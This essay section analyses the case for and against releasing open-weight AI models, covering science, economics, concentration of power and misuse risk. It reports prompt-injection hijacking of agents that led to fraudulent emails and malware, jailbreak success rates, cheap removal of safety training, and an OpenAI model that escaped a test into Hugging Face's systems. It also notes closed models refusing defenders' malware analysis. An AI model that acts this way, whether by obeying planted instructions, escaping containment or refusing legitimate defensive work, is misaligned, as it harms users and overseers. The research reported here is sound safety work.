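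In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights, the code for running it and a free database of predicted structures. It did not release the training code, and it barred commercial use of the weights until January 2022. Other groups soon extended the model to protein design and to predicting how proteins fit together. BindCraft, a program by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. It starts with a random protein and has the model predict how it would attach. It then calculates, back through all the model's layers, which changes to the protein's sequence would improve the fit, makes them, and repeats. This requires the weights, because a web service that returns only finished structures doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a small change in the sequence.

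AlphaFold 3, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. This time DeepMind released no code, only a written outline of the program and a website that allowed ten predictions a day. The website could not handle new drug-like molecules, although predicting how such molecules bind was one of the paper's main claims. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested to the journal in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody could check the results or build on them. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter.

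DeepMind's reason was partly commercial, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. According to a *Nature* report reposted by Human Progress, DeepMind thought a website balanced researchers' access against Isomorphic's commercial interests. Days after the paper appeared, when the letter had more than 500 signatures, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November. Companies could not get the weights, and Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that they would have to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval to get them.

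By then, other groups had nearly finished rebuilding AlphaFold 3. That same month, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, which they built from DeepMind's published description. They released its weights, training code and data under a permissive licence because they wanted companies to be able to use it too, Ouyang wrote for MIT's Jameel Clinic. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. A larger group led from Columbia University launched OpenFold3 in October 2025, and in March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium published the data needed to retrain it.

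Academics waited six months to run AlphaFold 3 at scale, companies waited about as long for a substitute, and 22 months passed before OpenFold3 was available with its full training data. Several teams spent much of that time redoing work that DeepMind had already done. The substitutes are still slightly worse at some tasks. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which matters a great deal for drug design. The OpenFold Consortium also names antibodies as a weak point of OpenFold3 and of the field.

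The AlphaFold 3 case supports open science, but it is weaker evidence for publishing weights. The teams were able to rebuild the model without its weights because DeepMind had described the method in detail and the main training data is in the Protein Data Bank. Leading language models usually come with neither a full description nor their data, and they cost far more to train. It is also unclear whether DeepMind would have built AlphaFold 3 if it had expected to give it away. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 US government review of open weights, raises the similar worry that reliance on open models could weaken the incentive for expensive research.

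Economists who have tried to measure AlphaFold 2's effect on biology find smaller and more mixed effects than its reputation suggests. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein find that laboratories kept working out protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, but changed how they did it. According to the NBER's summary of their results, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, by the end of the study more than half of the new structures for proteins with no known close relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

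Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared 530,495 proteins by the quality of AlphaFold's predictions for them. Experimental structures rose by 41% where the predictions were usable throughout, but the extra work went mostly to proteins that scientists had already studied. Hill and Stein's finding of a flat total could still be right, because a comparison between proteins also counts effort that moved from one protein to another. The evidence on novelty conflicts. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked the model to 2.5% more publications per researcher and 5.1% more per laboratory, about the same as other leading advances in the field. DeepMind supported that study, though the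 Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report.

None of these studies separates the effect of openness from the effect of having the tool. Many biologists only looked up structures in the free database, which DeepMind could have offered without releasing the weights. Work like BindCraft is better evidence of the weights' value than the publication counts are.

### How much research runs on open models

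Open models are already the more common choice in the language-technology papers that Dong and colleagues examined. Of the papers since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed model from one of the three big American providers. Many used both.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured the use of language models across science. Software searched 21 million articles for the names of models and judged from the surrounding text whether the researchers had used the model or just mentioned it, which left 157,446 papers. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. GPT models accounted for 44.2% of such papers, down from 80.9% in 2023. Among papers that compared several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one, but this is weaker evidence of what researchers prefer, because a thorough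 comparison includes everything.

Dunivin warns against reading this as a turn towards open science. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in the single-family papers, and Chinese institutions account for much of the growth. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that authors at Chinese institutions chose an open-weight model about 52% of the time, compared with about 28% for authors with no visible link to China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so many of these researchers were probably picking the best model they could get. That access is still a benefit of open release, but it has little to do with inspecting models or reproducing results.

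### Safety research on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to come close to the best closed models at reasoning. It reasons by writing out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, showed users only a summary of its working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) credits R1's release with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and cites two studies.

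Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues gave R1 harmful requests and found that its reasoning was often more dangerous than its final answer. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed this. The company Goodfire trained a second network to break R1's activations down into thousands of simpler features, some of which were active when R1 flagged a possible mistake and went back a step. Strengthening a feature could change R1's behaviour, but often only after the model had written its usual opening phrase.

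Only Goodfire's study needed the weights. Zhou and colleagues needed to see the model's reasoning, which a closed service could also show. Casper and colleagues cite R1 as an example without counting the safety research that followed from it, so its release shows that such work is possible, but not how much has been done. Much of their paper is about how hard it is to make open models safe.

### What cheaper models could save

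*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so it used estimates for open-source software instead. The comparison is loose because software costs far less to make and run than models.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the best-known direct estimate, that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one account. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter and about 96% of the revenue, though open models cost roughly a sixth as much and scored around 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

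Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that switching would have saved these customers between 57% and 80% of total spending on OpenRouter, depending on how the models were matched. Because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, they applied these percentages to three estimates of total market spending, ranging from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. The estimated savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

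This is money that customers did not save. For the benefit they did get, Nagle and Yue asked what it would cost to move the existing users of open models to closed ones, and arrived at $350 million to $1.23 billion. The larger figure also assumes that benchmarks capture quality, although open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. And it leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, can be considerable for a company that has built its systems around a closed model. On the other side, it ignores the value of fine-tuning and of research that builds on open models, which could be larger than the savings. (Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.)

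Customers have since moved toward open models, as Nagle and Yue expected. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, even as their own traffic nearly tripled. These figures aren't directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's, but the change is large. The best open models have also become more expensive. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly four times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5. Customers who want the strongest open model may therefore not get the savings estimated from 2025 prices.

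### Whether vetted access would be enough

Critics of open release can accept nearly all of this and still object that science doesn't need public weights. A developer or a public institute could host the model and let approved researchers read and change its activations, fine-tune copies of it and return to old versions. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University, already lets researchers run such experiments remotely on large open models, and a closed developer could set up something similar. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If it also let researchers use those weights, they could repeat old experiments.

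Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internals without asking its developer. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The service did not let them look inside the model to see what had changed. OpenAI's own researchers could do so, and they found activations linked to the behaviour. Outside the company, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in small, open-weight Qwen models and found a direction in the activations whose removal sharply reduced it. Hosted access to GPT-4o's activations would have let outsiders do what OpenAI's staff did, but they would have needed OpenAI's permission.

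Supporters of open release reply that researchers should not have to ask the developer for access, because the developer would decide who gets in and which experiments are acceptable, including experiments that might embarrass it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the safety measures on closed models already make some research difficult or impossible. AlphaFold 3's approval system was quick for academics, but it shut out every company. The number of researchers is also a problem. Dong and colleagues counted 22,883 papers that used open-weight models in language technology alone, and no existing scheme vets researchers at close to that scale. An independent institute required to admit critics would meet part of this objection, but it would not help a hospital that has to keep its data on site or a start-up that wants to sell what it makes.

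The reply is much stronger for open models in general than for the most capable ones. The typical open model in Dong and colleagues' papers has about 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Most of this research would continue if developers kept publishing small and medium-sized models and held back the largest. Researchers use small models partly because they can't afford the hardware for big ones, and supporters of R1's release point out that some behaviour worth studying may appear only in the strongest systems. But few university groups could run a model the size of Kimi K3 without renting computers, and for the rest a well-run hosting scheme would be almost as good as having the weights.

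## The case from competition and the spread of power

Giving approved researchers hosted access would leave a model's owner in control of it. Many supporters of open release object to that control more than to anything else about closed models. They do not want a few companies or governments to decide who may use the strongest AI, at what price and for what purposes.

### Why supporters want AI in many hands

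Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports her view in its summary of an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. Published weights come close to this, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and the developer can't keep it from a rival, a critic or a foreign university, as the developer of a closed model can.

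Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a company controlling access to the most advanced AI can begin to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. He thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". His objection also applies to the open release he supports, because a developer that publishes weights makes a decision for everyone else that nobody can reverse.

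Thinking Machines, an American start-up that publishes its Inkling models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that people who use AI at work know best what it should do in their jobs and should be able to shape their models directly. The company fears that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI will become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. It also accepts that a release cannot be undone and opposes publishing weights indiscriminately.

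Others put individual freedom first. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, her questions go to a company that may have to hand them to a government, whereas an open model running on her own laptop keeps them private. Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

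The best-known statement of the economic argument is an industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its website. Its signatories say that competition stops the gains from AI ending up "in a few hands", and that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. When several companies host the same model, a customer can switch hosts without switching models, which limits what any host can charge. A customer that runs the model itself doesn't need a host. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

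These arguments don't settle whether a particular model should be public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper that Seger led, counts decentralised control among the benefits of openness but concludes that the risks of releasing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits.

### National independence

The July letter also appeals to American leadership and "sovereignty", which are different aims from spreading power. A government that wants independence needs models it can run and change without another country's permission. A closed national model could meet that need while leaving its citizens dependent on a single supplier. With an open model, every country could run its own copy and still rely on one or two countries for the next version.

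Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. That would give the world a second large supplier, but most countries would still depend on foreign developers. Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, open and closed, while Chinese developers produced 35 and France and Britain produced one each.

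### Free models and paid chips

In his lecture, Lambert lists a commercial reason for openness separately from the worry about power. He says large companies want to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. A company that sells ink gains if printers become cheap and interchangeable, because people then buy more ink.

Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it benefits when models are cheap. Suppose a bank budgets $1 million a year for AI, and the developer of a closed model spends $600,000 of that on computing and keeps the rest. If the bank switches to a free model, it can spend the whole $1 million on computing. Who buys the chips also matters to Nvidia, because Google and Amazon design their own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that many buyers who run open models,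 such as regional cloud companies and businesses with their own servers, have no in-house chip to use instead. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) similarly argues that Nvidia benefits when training is spread across many companies that are each too weak to develop chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. The first 25 signatories included server makers, cloud companies and investors, as well as model developers, all of which already published weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that OpenAI then joined. Google and Amazon are now on the list too, and it had passed 270 names by 3 August. Anthropic has not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. The signatories ask governments for support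 and restraint but don't commit to releasing anything, so a company with closed models could sign without having to release them.

Opponents of open release have interests at stake too. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that academics like him support openness because their research depends on it.

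In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has warned that openness can become a cover for further consolidation. This deal shows how that might happen, since the models would remain free while Nvidia owned the main place to get them and sold most of the chips that run them.

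### Whose models people download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed country figures. It tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and assigns each to the region where its developer has its headquarters.

| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Share of new adaptations, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
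| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 56% | 70% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 36% | 26% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% | 4% |

An adaptation here is a new model made by fine-tuning one of the tracked models. The American share in the last column is 100% minus the shares of the other two regions. "Europe" in this count includes only the models of the French company Mistral and Hugging Face's own small models. Its share peaked at 58% in January 2024, when Mistral made the most popular open models.

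The table shows where models come from, but evidence about where their users are is patchier. In a 2025 survey of 292 European users and developers of AI, 87% said they would be willing to use Chinese models. In the United States, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

Download counts also favour small models, because automated software downloads them repeatedly. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. Lambert and Brand therefore compared models of similar size, and found that two large American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did far better than DeepSeek V3.2. Their data exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, and end before the American releases of autumn 2026. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) thinks Amazon's Ergo has put American open models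 in their best position for some time.

Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million downloads by March 2026, or 46% of the total, and Meta's Llama had 476 million, or 23%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results, which gives 1 for a monopoly and nearly 0 for a market of many tiny firms. Qwen and Llama by themselves contribute

0.46² + 0.23² ≈ 0.26

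and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Downloads are not sales, so the comparison is rough, but it does suggest that open release has not produced an even spread of developers.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found much more diversity. They counted models for text, images, sound and video, and credited each download to whoever had uploaded that version. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads, American developers 15.8%, unaffiliated individuals 33.8%, and online or international groups 23.8%. Many of the popular uploads were compressed or adapted versions of a large company's model. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of all downloads.

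Open model development can be both concentrated and widely spread, because a few companies do the expensive training and thousands of people then adapt the results without needing permission. A large market share also gives the developer of an open model less power than it would give a closed provider. Alibaba can't cut off someone who has already downloaded Qwen, and users can leave quickly. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text processed by the ten most-used open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to nothing a year later.

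### Chips, skill and the next release

Publishing a model's weights lets more people use and adapt it, but does little to give them the means of making one. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) concludes that open models also need public infrastructure, because only a few organisations can currently supply the computing, further training and oversight that make a model useful. Even if the weights are a public good in economists' terms, the chips are not, because two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. The July letter's signatories also ask for wider access to computing.

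Open release does a little more to spread skill. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, argues that open science will spread the scarce expertise needed to build leading models and so increase their variety. That argument fits fully open models such as Olmo better than open-weight ones, because weights alone do not show how to carry out the next training run.

Artzi observes that volunteers can give their time to open-source software, but training a model requires buying hardware and electricity. Some open-weight laboratories have struggled to raise money because investors see less profit in a free product. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet specified standards of performance and safety.

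Until someone funds them that way, releases will last only as long as they suit the developer. Meta and Alibaba already keep some of their strongest models closed. Amazon, Meta and Moonshot AI have tried licences that make large resellers negotiate terms, and Lambert says it is crucial to find out whether these bring in enough money to sustain the releases. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports many of the leading open laboratories, though outsiders can't tell how much, and the state could also discourage releases. In the United States, a lot depends on Huang. Gladstein reports that when Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia in 2026, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights might fade.

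The debate also rests on a disagreement about where power in AI comes from. If it comes mostly from selling AI to businesses, a free model that is a few months behind limits what the leading companies can charge. The fall in closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic in 2026 suggests that many customers find such a model good enough. But if power comes from having the strongest system first, such as in military planning or AI research, open models that trail by several months do much less to spread it.

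### Security and political slant in DeepSeek and Kimi

The most capable open models are Chinese, so many users now depend on choices made by Chinese developers. CAISI, the AI centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025.

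CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by planting instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

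Hijacking is the more serious weakness for someone who runs the model privately, since the attacker turns the user's agent against them. Jailbreaks matter more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public. People who want to misuse a downloaded model don't need a jailbreak, because they can remove the safeguards. The newer Chinese models may be improving. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model was potentially more resistant to both attacks than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

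The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the absolute rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reports a larger difference between languages, with Kimi agreeing with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

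These tests come from a government with a stake in the result. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI looked only for Chinese talking points, so its results don't measure American slants. More recent evidence on propaganda is also missing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda.

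Supporters of open release reply that users can retrain a slanted model, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. Versions of DeepSeek that developers had modified to stop refusing sensitive questions still gave slanted answers. The study was qualitative, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for it. The freedom to modify a model also helps governments, not only dissidents. The study mentions cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which people had adapted Chinese models to censor human-rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights.

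*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more encouraging result from the company CTGT. CTGT used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a second model for financial work, then tested both models on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The second model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. CTGT tried this with only one pair of models and doesn't know why it worked. Its method differs from fine-tuning DeepSeek itself, so the result does not contradict Colville and colleagues. Albergotti adds that nobody has produced solid evidence of the hidden backdoors that some American officials fear.

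### What users keep after a download

Relying on an open model also carries less risk of losing access than relying on a closed one. If Moonshot AI shut down, or Beijing banned further releases, anyone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could still run and retrain it. The provider of a closed model, or a government that regulates the provider, can end a customer's access at any time. A hospital or a small country might reasonably choose a somewhat weaker open model to avoid that risk.

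The copy does fall behind. If the tasks that closed models can complete keep doubling in length every 5.5 months, then after a year without updates they will be

2^(12 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 4.5

times as long as when the user downloaded the model. Fine-tuning can add new knowledge and skills, but probably not enough to make up that difference. A developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded either, so a model that is easy to hijack stays that way until its user retrains or replaces it.

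## The case against releasing the most capable models

A hospital can probably live with the fact that the developer of its open model can't repair downloaded copies. Opponents of releasing the most capable models fear a much worse version of the same problem, in which a model can help a small group do enormous damage and nobody can withdraw it. Few of them object to open models in general. Their argument applies only above some level of capability, and it runs roughly as follows:

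1. Some capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or to attack a power grid, could let a few people cause grave harm.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, see what people do with them or make anyone install a fix.
3. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning.
4. So above some level of capability, developers should keep the weights closed.

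The fourth step, the conclusion, also assumes that the likely harm outweighs what the public loses when the weights stay closed, and that keeping them closed would prevent a good part of that harm. Someone who accepts the first three steps can still reject the conclusion by disputing either assumption.

### What its supporters ask for

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) warns of "extreme risks", citing a definition that starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It says that the models of that year probably did not pose such risks, but advises developers to assume that the next generation might. It also argues that other arrangements, such as special access for auditors and researchers, could provide many of the benefits of openness at less risk. It concludes that developers should not publish some highly capable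 models, "at least not initially", though better defences might make release safe later.

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives developers advice based on a similar view. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, released the first version for public comment in October 2023. On its website, a developer picks a type of model and release, and usually gets a long list of recommended practices. A developer that picks "frontier" and "open" instead gets only advice to begin with restricted access and a staged rollout. According to the guidance, open access may become viable later if developers can show that their safeguards are adequate. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklists also leave out open release of frontier models.

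The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, supports much of the reasoning against release but does not adopt the conclusion. It agrees that release is irreversible and that safeguards on open models are easier to remove. But it says the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

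After reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models, Amodei wrote in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are open, because the worst model might be one trained in secret for an army.

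Misuse and models with bad aims of their own come second on his list. Here he does think open models may be riskier, because it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he says a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks for three other measures:

- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
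- action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another;
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, but the statement doesn't set a pass mark. Requiring tests is a weaker demand than keeping the weights closed, though it could have the same effect in some cases. If testers first fine-tune an open model, as an attacker would, it may fail where a closed model with the same abilities passes.

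### How much a few people could do

The first premise rests partly on how cheap a finished model is to run. Seger and her co-authors estimated that Meta's Llama 2 70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Anyone could then run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour, so the training budget would have paid for roughly 50 to 100 years of use. Kimi K3 is much larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and needs at least 20 chips with the same memory, but at the same price per chip that is still only about $40 an hour. An attacker may not need many hours, because a single flaw in the right software could be enough to disrupt critical infrastructure.

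But renting computers is rarely the hardest part of an attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that answers questions well may not supply them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. These results are a warning sign, but they don't show how much closer a model would bring a novice to a working weapon.

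Amodei worries about biology in particular because defence is slow. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In cybersecurity, defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days. A single capability threshold for every field would therefore make little sense.

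### Recall, repair and theft

Few people dispute that published model weights cannot be taken back, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers.

Users of an open model may not want its safety updates. People who run ordinary software usually gain from a security patch, because the flaw puts them at risk. But Seger and her co-authors point out that a safety update to a model often takes something away from its users, such as an image generator's ability to produce nudes. Those who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version, and attackers have the strongest reason to do so.

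Closed weights can leak too, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did, and Seger and her co-authors expected such leaks to be frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. But it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some of the necessary security work, such as protecting hardware supply chains, would probably take years. A theft could be worse than a planned release, because closed models are on average more capable and their developers have not prepared them for public release.

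Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models, and many of the companies doing it publish their own models. If he is right, an American company that keeps its weights closed may still see similar abilities in an open model soon afterwards.

These leaks weaken the case for closure but don't defeat it. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a public release also reaches small groups that could never have stolen or distilled one. The larger difficulty is that other developers may supply comparable models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American companies would keep such models from malicious people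 elsewhere.

A company that withholds its weights while others publish theirs mostly delays public access to similar models. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders, but it is much less useful if nobody prepares. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, including even the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has an interest in stopping them too.

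### Safeguards that users can remove

Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Anyone running the model can switch these off, and for Stable Diffusion this meant deleting one line of code, according to Seger and her co-authors. Safety training changes the model's weights, so removing it takes slightly more work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one group that used LoRA to undo the safety training of the chat version of Llama 2 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another group needed only about 100 examples to undo a model's safety training.

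Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, most users can download it instead of disabling the safeguards themselves.

Closed models are far from secure, however. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also describes researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered. Jailbreaks often work as well. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* said that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, *p*, and none affected the others, then

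1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 0.067, or about one success in 15 attempts. After 50 attempts, an attacker would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

In practice, attempts affect one another, because attackers learn from failures and the developer can react. The calculation still shows that much of a closed model's advantage comes from monitoring. Refusals alone may not stop a persistent attacker, but the company can notice a customer who has sent 50 suspicious requests, close the account and correct the weakness for everyone. The developer of an open model cannot see what an attacker does with a downloaded copy. A company that monitors its closed model badly therefore loses much of this advantage.

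### Whether more eyes make models safer

Supporters of open release argue that more people can find a model's flaws when everyone can inspect it. This has worked well for software. Seger and her co-authors doubt that it will work as well for models, and base their view on a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. In that framework, whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on the answers to several questions:

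- Would attackers have got the information anyway?
- Can each side understand it and put it to use?
- How many more people will work on defences?
- Does a good fix exist?
- How easily does the fix reach everyone who needs it?

Attackers can often find software flaws without help, and patches usually remove those flaws completely and install automatically. Flaws in a model are harder to fix because researchers often can't tell what causes them, and old copies of the model stay in use. Seger and her co-authors call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary from model to model.

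In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and her co-authors cite this as a danger of release, because publishing one model exposed weaknesses in others. But the example also supports release, because the developers of the closed models learned from the research about a weakness that a criminal could have found in the same way.

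Cybersecurity defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall writes that Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Developers of closed models could prevent such refusals by giving trusted defenders special access, and some do. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find this access much harder to get.

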